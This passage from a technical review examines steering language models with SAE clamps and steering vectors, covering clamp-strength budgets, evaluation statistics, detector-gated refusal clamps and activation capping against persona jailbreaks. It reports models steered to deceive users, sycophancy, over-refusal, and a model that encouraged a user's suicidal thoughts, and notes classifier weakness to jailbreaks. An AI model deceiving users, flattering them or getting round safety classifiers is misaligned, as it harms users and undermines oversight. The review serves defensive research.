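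But more specific features also split a concept among themselves. Ronge and colleagues recount that one San Francisco feature in Anthropic's SAE with 1 million entries became two in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. Clamping one of the eleven probably captures less of the concept, so an operator might need a higher value or several clamps to get the same effect. These narrower features may not differ in any useful way either. In one layer of Llama, Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features and tested them on words chosen to suit each description, but the features did not respond most strongly to the words chosen for them.

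There is little direct evidence about the effect of SAE size. Duan repeated the Llama experiment with an SAE four times as large, using the same model, layers and texts. The statistics still predicted side effects, though somewhat less well, but the features that the same method chose as clean were no longer significantly better on either main measure. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Qwen3-1.7B. Replacing attention-layer outputs with the larger SAE's reconstruction preserved the model's performance less reliably than using the smaller SAE's. This matters mainly for clamps that discard the reconstruction error.

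None of these studies clamped the same behaviour with a small and a large SAE and compared benchmark scores, so the question remains open. In the Llama results, two refusal features from the same SAE reduced GSM8K scores by amounts that differed by 38 points at the same refusal rate. Testing more features from an existing SAE is therefore a sensible first step, since it takes less compute than training a larger one.

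## Choosing a clamp value under a limit on capability loss

A developer who has narrowed the candidates to a few features still has to choose how strongly to clamp them, and statistics that are quick to compute aren't enough to make that choice. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) examined steering vectors for 50 behaviours and found that the separation between a vector's positive and negative examples explained only 0.2% of the variation in how well it steered. The developer therefore has to test different strengths, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out is mostly done ad hoc.

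A developer can choose more systematically by deciding in advance how many percentage points of accuracy the model may lose on a set of protected tests, then looking for the setting with the largest target effect within that limit. Raj followed this procedure in full on four open models. The experiments used steering vectors, not SAE clamps, so the numbers may not carry over, but the steps would be the same.

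### The order of the steps

1. Fix the budget, the protected tests and the scoring rules.
2. Divide the questions into a selection set and a confirmation set.
3. On the selection set, choose the feature or direction, the layer and the strength.
4. Freeze all of these, along with the prompts and the choice of tokens to clamp.
5. Run the frozen setting once on the confirmation set.
6. If it fails, reject it, and don't try a nearby value on the same questions.

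A developer has to set the limit on capability loss before measuring it, because someone who has already seen a loss of 2.8 points can easily decide that 3 points is acceptable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying the limit to something outside the experiment, such as a service agreement, rather than picking a round number. Few people set a limit at all. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with an acceptable difference stated in advance.

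Scoring rules belong in the first step because they can affect measured accuracy more than clamping does. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's GSM8K solutions, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

The ban on retuning limits the chance that a harmful setting passes by luck. Suppose ten clamp values each cause a true loss equal to the budget. A check based on a 95% confidence interval would wrongly pass each one about 2.5% of the time. If the developer tried all ten and the results were independent, at least one would pass about 22% of the time. After a failure, the developer can leave the model unclamped, or choose another value using the selection set and confirm it on new questions.

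### Raj's constraint

Raj used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The seven behaviours were refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, acceptance of correction or shutdown, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Each behaviour had separate sets of examples for building the vector, choosing the setting and testing it. For refusal, these sets contained 275, 92 and 91 examples.

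Raj chose the layer first, based only on behaviour. Raj scanned every layer at strengths of −1 and 1 to find a promising region, then tested nine layers there at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and chose the layer where steering towards the behaviour and away from it had the largest combined effect.

Capability entered only when Raj chose the strength at that layer. The protected tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, with 1,418 to 1,500 selection questions each. For each test $k$ and strength $\alpha$, let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy from the unsteered model. A strength is allowed under a budget of $\varepsilon$ if

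$$C(\alpha) = \min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Suppose accuracy changes by −0.5, −0.2 and +0.3 points on the three tests, and each confidence interval extends 1.2 points either way. The lower bounds are −1.7, −1.4 and −0.9, so $C$ is −1.7. This strength meets a 3-point limit but not a 1-point limit, even though the largest measured loss is 0.5 points.

Using the lower bound means an intervention can't pass merely because a test has too few questions to detect the harm. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes using it when a new model has practical advantages over an old one and only needs to avoid being meaningfully worse. Taking the minimum over the tests also prevents a gain on science questions from cancelling a loss in general knowledge.

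Raj chose the allowed strength with the largest effect on the behaviour. Zero was always allowed, so the procedure could leave the model unsteered.

Other studies choose the strength differently. Yang and colleagues rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the target concept, for relevance and for fluency, and chose the strength with the highest average of

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

where $C$, $I$ and $F$ are the three ratings, and $O$ is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and so does one with 1, 2 and 2. Steering can therefore lose a point of relevance and make up for it with a point of the target concept, and knowledge and reasoning don't count at all. They also chose the strength on the same prompts they used for evaluation, which they acknowledge may make the results somewhat optimistic.

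Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, used separate calibration data to choose the strength that best controlled the behaviour, and checked capability only afterwards. A method can fail that check even if a slightly weaker setting would have passed. When strengths were nearly tied, they preferred one whose neighbours worked about as well over one whose neighbours worked much worse. This rule would also suit clamps.

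Raj's procedure has a similar weakness because it chooses the layer before measuring any capability. It would discard a layer with a slightly smaller effect on behaviour even if using that layer did much less damage. The same problem arises when choosing a feature for an SAE clamp, since two refusal features in Llama 3.1 8B had very different effects on arithmetic at the same refusal rate. A developer could avoid it by running the capability tests on several features or layers before choosing one.

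### How many settings passed

Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases for each budget.

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Behaviour confirmed | Capability confirmed | Both confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour were similar on new examples. Across the 109 distinct settings, steering changed the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points during selection and 12.4 on the final test. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.945. When the limit on capability loss was 1 point, almost every failure was on capability.

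Developers should expect some chosen strengths to exceed the limit on new questions. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so the procedure tends to choose a strength close to the limit. Some strengths fall within the limit only by luck on the selection questions, and that luck doesn't carry over to the confirmation set. A developer therefore shouldn't report the selection score as the capability cost.

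Relaxing the limit on capability loss from 1 point to 3 made many more settings usable, while going from 3 to 5 added only three confirmed cases. At 3 points, the share that passed both checks ranged from 8 of 14 for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5. The tests were too small to establish whether steering usually lowers capability by more than a point, so the low pass rate at 1 point doesn't show that it does.

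### Why a 1-point budget needs thousands of questions

Suppose that a clamp does no net harm but changes whether the model is right on 8% of questions. Out of 1,500 questions, 60 answers go from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same. The uncertainty depends on the number of these flips. If a fraction $f$ of the $n$ answers flip and the true change is zero, the standard error of the measured change is

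$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{f/n}$$

With $f = 0.08$ and $n = 1{,}500$, the standard error is 0.73 points. The clamp left the measured score unchanged, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from −1.4 to 1.4 points. The clamp therefore fails a 1-point limit on capability loss. To pass, it would have to raise the score by at least 0.4 points. A one-sided 95% bound uses 1.645 standard errors, which still allows a loss of 1.2 points, so the clamp fails under that bound too.

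Bringing the margin down to 1 point takes about 3,100 questions. Even then, a harmless clamp would pass only half the time, because half of all samples would show a small loss by chance. To give it an 80% chance of passing on one test, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 f}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the budget as a fraction.

| Answers that flip | 1-point budget, 50% chance | 1-point budget, 80% chance | 3-point budget, 80% chance |
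|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,500 | 3,100 | 350 |
| 8% | 3,100 | 6,300 | 700 |
| 20% | 7,700 | 15,700 | 1,700 |

Singh gives the same formula with 1.645 in place of 1.96, which reduces 6,300 to about 4,900. In both versions, halving the budget quadruples the number of questions. (Singh presents the formula for showing that two models differ by less than the margin in either direction. For that purpose the chance of success would be about 60%, not 80%, but the figure is right for a budget that limits only losses.)

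Requiring a pass on several tests makes passing harder still. Raj's confirmation sets had 1,500 questions each for MMLU and HellaSwag, and 1,172 for ARC-Challenge. A harmless steering vector that flipped 2% of the answers would pass all three at a 1-point budget about 41% of the time, close to the 37.5% that did pass. Raj doesn't report flip rates, so this is only an illustration, but it supports Raj's warning that the 1-point results may reflect cautious confidence bounds as well as real damage. At a 3-point budget, a harmless vector would pass about 92% of the time even if it flipped 8% of the answers. The capability failures at 3 points (11 of 55) are therefore better evidence of real losses.

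These calculations assume that the developer compares the two models question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the advantage with the variance of the difference between two scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

If both models tend to get the same questions right, the covariance is large and most of the noise cancels. An unpaired comparison ignores this covariance. At 65% accuracy on 1,500 questions, its margin of error would be 3.4 points instead of 1.4.

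*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons between different models. Pairing should help more when comparing a clamped model with its baseline, because the two have the same weights. Singh found a factor of about 4 for compressed models and their originals, which are also closely related.

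Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. A model's answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. This matters for clamps because their damage can be concentrated in certain subjects, as it was in Phi-3 Mini. The developer should keep related questions together when dividing them between choosing the clamp value and confirming it, and calculate the standard error from groups rather than individual questions.

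Random sampling also flips some answers even without a clamp, and running the unmodified model twice shows how many. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise, but Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce it, since that changes the model being tested.

### Equal scores can hide different answers

A compressed model stores its weights less precisely to save memory. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that several kinds of compression changed accuracy by no more than 2 points but flipped as many as 13.6% of answers. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In the 145 comparisons where both models had the same accuracy, the median share of flipped answers was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a third of the answers flipped, half from wrong to right and half from right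 to wrong.

Dutta and colleagues found that models are less confident in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more readily. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the originally incorrect MMLU answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the correct ones. Only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer on a four-option question is right, but random damage still corrects many answers, and these gains offset much of the loss.

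Clamps may behave differently from compression, which acts much like random noise. A clamp pushes every token in the same direction, so its gains and losses need not balance. The strongest refusal clamp on Phi-3 Mini made the model favour the letter C, which would turn some wrong answers into right ones for reasons unrelated to knowledge. An evaluator should report losses and gains separately, because a clamp that breaks 60 answers and repairs 60 others leaves accuracy unchanged, even though users who relied on the broken answers would notice.

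The same arithmetic can be applied to an actual clamp, on Llama's refusal feature 28305. The published MMLU and GSM8K scores would permit clamps of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0 under limits of 1, 3 and 5 points respectively. On the full MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the margin of error would be about half a point if 8% of answers flipped. With that margin, the clamps at 0.5 and 1.5 would still pass, but the loss at 2.0, measured at 4.57 points, could be slightly more than 5. The 5-point limit would therefore also lead to a clamp of 1.5. The chosen value would then need to be confirmed on new questions.

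### Abilities outside the protected tests

A budget limits losses only on the tests it includes. Raj found an average drop of 10.24 points on GSM8K and a 6.63% rise in perplexity at settings chosen under the 3-point budget, which included neither test.

The obvious remedy is to add GSM8K to the protected tests, which would take far more than the 64 problems Raj used. The full test of 1,319 problems is enough to check a 3-point limit if 8% of answers flip, but not if 20% do. Dutta and colleagues saw flip rates of 12% to 30% on GSM8K under some kinds of compression. A developer may have to accept a looser limit for reasoning or add problems from similar tests.

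The target effect also needs confirming in free text, where steering towards refusal did not increase refusals in Raj's tests. The same tests covered two other behaviours, with 24 prompts for each. A judging model scored the answers from 0 to 4, with no information about which model or condition had produced them.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
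| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose and fell as intended. Hallucination scores rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, which looks more like a general disturbance of the model than control over hallucination. Nobody has shown that the automated scores agree with human ones, and 24 prompts is a small sample.

Effects can also weaken on new subjects. When Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language technology and tested them on politics, or the reverse, 14 of 16 effects kept the intended sign. But among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median case kept less than half of that effect. Ding and colleagues also kept each strength fixed while changing how the prompts were framed. For one vector meant to reduce hallucination in Llama 2 7B, adding a role to the prompt lowered the average probability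 of the intended answer from 0.78 to 0.67.

### Checking that the direction matters

A setting can pass all of these checks even though its effect comes from disturbing the model and not from the chosen direction. Raj tested for this at all 109 frozen settings, comparing each real vector with three kinds of substitute:

- **Random directions of equal length** test whether the size of the push alone is enough.
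- **Shuffled labels** keep the examples and the method of building the vector. For each contrasting pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the positive and negative answers before averaging.
- **Random directions matched on output disturbance** change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does, to within 10% in KL divergence.

All three kinds of substitute vector had average effects close to zero. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the substitutes' effects at 105 settings for equal length, 92 for matched disturbance and 79 for shuffled labels. These counts are rough because each setting had only 20 substitutes of each kind, which puts that percentile close to the highest value drawn.

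Shuffling gave the lowest count partly because it doesn't fully remove the original direction. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) rebuilt 320 shuffled versions of a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. About a quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and a similar number would be expected to point strongly the opposite way. Their opposite effects cancel in the average, so shuffling can appear to remove more of the original direction than it does.

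The reason is that the differences between paired examples share much of their direction. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, and $u$ the direction of their average, with length one. With random signs on $n$ pairs, the part of the shuffled vector along $u$ has a typical size of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square. Its whole length is about $\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)/\sqrt{n}$. The typical cosine is therefore

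$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

The number of pairs cancels out, so adding more pairs doesn't solve the problem. For the Qwen vector, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, but all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. These four raised the real vector's adjusted p-value to 0.016, so it missed the study's preregistered threshold of less than 0.01. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with any such comparison, so that readers can see how much the shuffled vectors differed from the real one.

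In their study, 320 random directions that disturbed the model as much as the real vector did produced 26.5% of its effect on average, though none equalled it. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so any effect that reverses with the direction should average out. The remaining effect probably came from the disturbance itself, which seems to have pushed this model towards the less sycophantic answer.

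Raj's near-zero averages don't rule out a similar effect, because they combine steering towards each behaviour with steering away from it. A general drift would help one and hinder the other, so its effects could cancel out in the average. A developer who only wants to increase refusals should test the random controls in that direction alone, because a badly disturbed model can produce text that a classifier counts as refusal.

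The developer should also check that the vector changes behaviour only where it should. Luo and colleagues tested vectors against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, using one prompt in which the user was wrong about the fact and another in which the user was right. They scored each model in two ways, which gave four results. All four improved when the user was wrong, but three got worse when the user was right. Those vectors had apparently made the model more inclined to disagree, whatever the facts. For a refusal clamp, the equivalent test uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the developer should set a limit on over-refusal before choosing the clamp value.

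## Clamping only when needed and only as far as needed

A clamp chosen under a strict budget still acts on every prompt, though most prompts need no extra refusal. Several groups have tried to get the same benefit with less loss of capability. Some leave the clamp off until a detector flags the prompt. Others move activations only when they fall below a threshold, or steer along directions that ordinary text barely activates.

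### Clamping only flagged prompts

O'Brien and colleagues tested conditional clamping in an appendix. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier labelled each prompt harmful or harmless, and the researchers clamped feature 22373 in Phi-3 Mini to 12 only for prompts labelled harmful.

| Phi-3 Mini | No clamp | Conditional clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.33% | 85.90% |
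| Harmful XSTest prompts refused | 90.50% | 94.50% |
| Harmless Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.03% | 9.10% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 21.60% | 22.00% |
| MMLU | 68.80% | 66.19% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 65.65% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 84.69% |

The same clamp had cut both MMLU and GSM8K scores to about 36% when it was left on for every prompt. The conditional version kept 27.6 of the 37.7 points that the always-on clamp had added to the refusal rate on harmful Wild Guard prompts. It lost the rest because the classifier labelled some harmful prompts harmless. If the mislabelled prompts were otherwise typical, the classifier caught about 73% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless ones.

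Clamping only when a detector flags a prompt reduces the average loss, but the clamp is just as damaging when it is applied. If the always-on clamp lowers the score by $L$ points and the detector flags a fraction $f$ of ordinary prompts, the average loss is roughly $fL$. For a clamp that takes 47 points off GSM8K, flagging 1% of word problems lowers the average score by about half a point, but the model would still solve only about a third of the flagged problems.

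The detector may not be the cause of some of the loss on MMLU. The researchers write that harmless prompts bypass the SAE, so every unflagged question should get the unmodified model's answer. Yet all three benchmark scores moved in the same direction as when the researchers ran the SAE with no clamp, and each ended within a point of its score in that run. Perhaps the SAE's reconstruction stayed in place on harmless prompts. If so, a true bypass would recover most of the 2.6 points.

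The Wild Guard refusal rates are also less reliable because the same classifier switched on the clamp and judged whether the model had refused. A prompt that confuses it in one role may confuse it in the other, and it is hard to tell which way this would shift the results. GPT-4o judged the XSTest answers, so the nearly unchanged refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts is better evidence that the clamp stayed off when it should have.

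Some of the Wild Guard prompts imitate real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. But the researchers didn't test the conditional clamp against the automated attacks they had used on the always-on version. They expect it to share the classifier's known weakness to jailbreaks. They suggest using the clamp only on prompts where the classifier is unsure. An operator could also simply block whatever the classifier flags.

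### Reading the condition from the model's own activations

O'Brien and colleagues took the idea from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Their method, known as CAST, needs no separate classifier, because it uses the activations that the model computes anyway. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which ran CAST as a baseline, sets out how it works:

1. Build a condition vector $c$ that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.
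2. While the model processes the prompt, compute the cosine similarity between the activations $h$ at an early layer and the condition vector, $h \cdot c / (\lVert h \rVert \lVert c \rVert)$.
3. If the similarity passes a threshold, add a refusal vector to the stream. Otherwise leave the model alone.

Lee and colleagues also reversed the comparison, which makes a model refuse every subject except a chosen one.

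The threshold determines which prompts are steered. *C-ΔΘ* and *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of side effects, both chose the CAST configuration with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags). F1 depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the sample. A detector that flags 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.95 on a sample with equal numbers of each. But if only 1 request in 100 is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests it flags 95 harmful and 495 harmless ones, so most of the steered requests are harmless. A developer who cares about capability should limit the share of harmless prompts flagged and measure that share on ordinary traffic.

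CAST can also fail when its condition works. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the condition fired on harmful prompts, but the steering then made the model produce repetitive text that was neither a refusal nor usable help. The judge scored this text as compliance, so the reported attack success was 100% for all three kinds of attack tested. Over-refusal stayed at 12.0%, the same as for the undefended model, though the over-refusal prompts came from the same distribution as the detector's training data.

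A good detector therefore doesn't make up for a bad clamp, because it only selects which prompts to clamp. The effect on those prompts still depends on the feature and the strength.

### Suppressing some features and boosting others

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined a detector with a different intervention to handle harmful requests presented as part of a plausible task, such as a film producer asking how to pass off a backer's untraceable cash as small crowdfunding donations. They argue that boosting refusal features may not be enough if the features that support the harmful answer stay active.

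REINS first lets the unsteered model begin its answer. It then uses gradients to find the SAE features that most support that beginning, and holds them at zero for every token of a new answer. It also adds fixed amounts to a set of refusal features, but only for the first few tokens. The researchers chose the refusal features from 16 sample refusals. They scored each feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = \mu_j^{\text{refusal}} - \max\big(\mu_j^{\text{neutral}},\ \mu_j^{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

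where each $\mu_j$ is the feature's average value on one type of answer. A feature that averages 3.0 on refusals and 2.8 on neutral answers scores only 0.2, because it probably tracks something that most answers share. The score is a sensible precaution, since most of the features that fired during Phi-3 Mini's refusal did not raise refusals when clamped. But it still selects features by when they fire, and not by what they do.

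The gate averages the SAE features over the prompt's tokens and compares the result with the typical difference between harmful and other prompts. The researchers set its threshold to catch as many harmful calibration prompts as possible while keeping the share of other prompts that open the gate below a fixed limit. The table gives results on their set of 900 disguised requests, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

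| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Harmful answers | Coherent refusals | Broken output | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Refusal features only | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 35.1% |
| REINS with gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 40.0% |

The adaptation of O'Brien and colleagues' method in the second row reduced harmful answers by 25 points without producing more refusals. Much of the reduction came from collapsed output. REINS produced real refusals, but without the gate it lowered each capability test score by almost 5 points. The gate removed nearly all of that loss and increased harmful answers by only 0.4 points. It also reduced unintended changes to other outputs from 26.4% to 0.1%.

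These small base models have not been trained to act as chat assistants, so the unsteered model refused almost nothing. The researchers also wrote the disguised requests to target this model and revised those that didn't work. The unsteered model's 90.3% failure rate is therefore partly a result of how the requests were written, and a model with ordinary refusal training would leave less room for improvement. REINS also requires extra computation for each flagged prompt, since the model has to start the answer twice and compute gradients in between.

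### Activation capping

A gate turns the clamp on or off for the whole prompt, whereas activation capping checks each token separately and makes a larger change the further the activation is outside its allowed range.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied it to a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three open models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant. They then subtracted the average activation in these roles from the average in the model's normal mode. Some jailbreaks work by assigning the model a persona that would agree to a harmful request, and these push activations towards the low end of this axis. The rule for capping is

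$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $\tau$ is the threshold. In this form the threshold is a floor, although the name suggests a ceiling.

Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $\tau = 5$. An activation of $(1, -1, 2)$ has a position of $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ along $v$, which is 5.2 below the threshold. The rule adds $5.2v$, which gives $(4.12, 3.16, 2)$, and the new position is exactly 5. An activation of $(8, 10, 1)$ has a position of 12.8, so the minimum is zero and nothing changes. A clamp that fixes the position at 5 would have lowered the second activation's position by 7.8.

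To choose the threshold, the researchers collected 912,000 answers, some in the normal mode and some in other roles, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their positions on the axis. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off and is close to the average position of the model's normal answers. If normal answers are spread evenly around that average, about half would fall below the threshold, so the cap probably changes a good deal of ordinary text. Most of these changes would be small, so they would do little damage.

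Capping one layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped several neighbouring layers at once:

| Model | Layers capped | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46 to 53 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 71 | 80 |

With these settings, capping reduced harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in relative terms, with no measured loss of capability. Before capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the researchers' three models, so a 60% cut would leave success rates of about 26% to 35%.

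The researchers tested capability on IFEval (541 problems), MMLU-Pro (1,400), GSM8K (1,000) and EQ-Bench (171). They included EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, because they suspected capping might weaken such skills. Some settings slightly improved some scores. To compare settings, the researchers summed the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. The samples are also too small to rule out modest losses. If capping switched 8% of the answers between right and wrong, the margin of error would be 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on IFEval.

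In an appendix, the researchers report that when they switched to faster software for running the models in a related experiment, scores were consistently 2% to 3% lower. That difference is as large as many of the losses being measured, so the baseline and the capped model have to run on the same software.

The four tests also don't measure how well a model writes fiction or plays a role, the abilities this cap seems most likely to harm. In the researchers' simulated conversations, requests for a particular authorial voice moved models away from the assistant end of the axis, just as jailbreaks do, and a cap would counteract both. The study doesn't measure how often a capped model refuses harmless requests either.

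### Steering limited by a decision boundary

Herbster and colleagues also left some tokens alone but moved the others further. They trained a simple classifier to separate activations on, for example, honest and dishonest answers, and used its decision boundary as the threshold. One of their methods moves every token below the boundary to a fixed target well inside the honest range. Another reflects each of these tokens across the boundary, so tokens that start further from it move further. The table compares these rules with a clamp and a cap, for a boundary at 2 and a target at 6.

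| Position before | Clamp to 6 | Cap at 2 | Move to target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +7 | +3 | +7 | +6 |
| 1.9 | +4.1 | +0.1 | +4.1 | +0.2 |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the danger of moving tokens to a target. A token just below the boundary gets a push of 4.1, while one just above it gets none. The mirror rule has no such jump, although the researchers multiplied its pushes by 3 or 4 in their main runs on Llama 3.3 70B.

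For those runs, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to deceive users or treat them dismissively, then measured how far steering restored its honesty or compassion, each scored from 0 to 100. Under a benign system prompt, the unsteered model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
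| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Constant vector | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Move to target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Under honesty steering, moving tokens to a target lowered MMLU by 16 points, a larger drop than adding a constant vector to every token caused. The researchers traced this to the position of the boundary, which they had fitted to honest and dishonest answers without ensuring that neutral text would fall on the honest side. In Llama, tokens from ordinary benchmark questions fell below or near the boundary, so the method classified many of them as dishonest and moved them to a target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same method reduced MMLU by only about 0.6 points, which supports this explanation.

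The mirror rule disturbed neutral tokens much less and lost only 3.3 points. But it also restored less honesty, so part of its advantage comes from doing less. A fair comparison would adjust each method until the honesty scores matched. The closest to this is a later experiment on toxicity, where the three methods raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 19.6 to between 79 and 85. At the strength used for the constant vector, the model steered with it won only 6% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the unsteered model, where 50% would mean no loss. The two boundary methods stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength. The difference is large, but the toxicity scores come from steering at layer 26 and the AlpacaEval results from steering at layer 29.

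The target method measurably lowers Llama's MMLU score, which also weakens Herbster and colleagues' reading of the *Among Us* experiment. They attribute the other players' extra wins to honesty on the grounds that neither boundary method measurably reduces capability. But the target method in Llama produced the larger rise in those wins.

### Edits that ordinary text hardly feels

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do without a threshold. They learn a matrix $\Delta$ that turns each activation into its own steering vector, so the steered activation is $h + \Delta h$. They choose the matrix so that

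$$\Delta h_{\text{harmless}} \approx 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta h_{\text{harmful}} \approx r$$

where $r$ is a refusal direction. To satisfy the first condition, they restrict the matrix to the null space of a sample of harmless activations, meaning the directions in which those activations have almost no component. Within that limit, they fit the second condition by least squares.

Suppose the stream has three numbers and harmless activations, such as $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 3, 0)$, always have zero in the third place. If a harmful prompt gives $(2, 1, 4)$, the matrix can return $r$ times a quarter of the third number, whatever the first two are. It then returns exactly $r$ for the harmful prompt and zero for the two harmless ones. But for a new kind of harmless prompt with an activation of $(2, 1, 1)$, it returns $r/4$, and this unwanted push grows in proportion to the steering strength.

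The protection therefore depends on how well the sample represents harmless text. A small sample leaves many directions unused just because it is small. For example, 3,000 activations in a stream of 4,096 numbers leave at least 1,096 directions unused, and other harmless text may well use some of them.

Sheng and colleagues report that *AlphaSteer* beat earlier steering methods at inducing refusal across a wide range of jailbreaks. In their visualisations, activations on harmless prompts generally stayed in place as the steering strength increased. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared *AlphaSteer* with its own method, which scales the push at each token, and found that *AlphaSteer* had the worse trade-off between toxicity and MMLU in all three models tested, with especially large losses in Qwen 2.5 7B. This comparison comes from a rival method's developers and concerns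 toxic text, whereas Sheng and colleagues designed *AlphaSteer* to make models refuse harmful requests. Still, it is a reason to test the null-space guarantee on one's own traffic.

*GAPS* (2026) narrows the intervention further, to individual numbers in the activations. A fixed gate first selects the numbers that reliably distinguish the unwanted concept from the wanted one. At each step of the answer, a second gate then steers only those whose current values fit the unwanted concept better than the wanted one. At a matched loss of capability, the method reduced Gemma 3's toxicity from 6.52% to 0.48%, and most of the improvement came from the second gate.

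The second gate assumes that the unwanted and wanted concepts are equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, if the unwanted concept has a prior probability $\pi$, a value $a$ is more likely than not to reflect that concept only when

$$\frac{p(a \mid \text{unwanted})}{p(a \mid \text{wanted})} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi}$$

With equal priors, the right-hand side is 1. If only 1% of contexts are toxic, it should be 99, so a gate set for equal priors will intervene far too readily on ordinary text. *GAPS* suggests a lower prior for mostly harmless traffic but leaves testing this to later work.

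### Which gains held on new data

The result for activation capping is the most exposed to selection effects. Lu and colleagues tried four thresholds and three widths at each of several depths, measured every combination on the same jailbreaks and the same four capability tests, and reported the best one, so its apparent lack of capability loss may be partly luck. They then used that setting to replay a few long conversations, including one in which Llama had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. The capped models responded better in each, which is new evidence for the target effect, but these conversations don't test capability.

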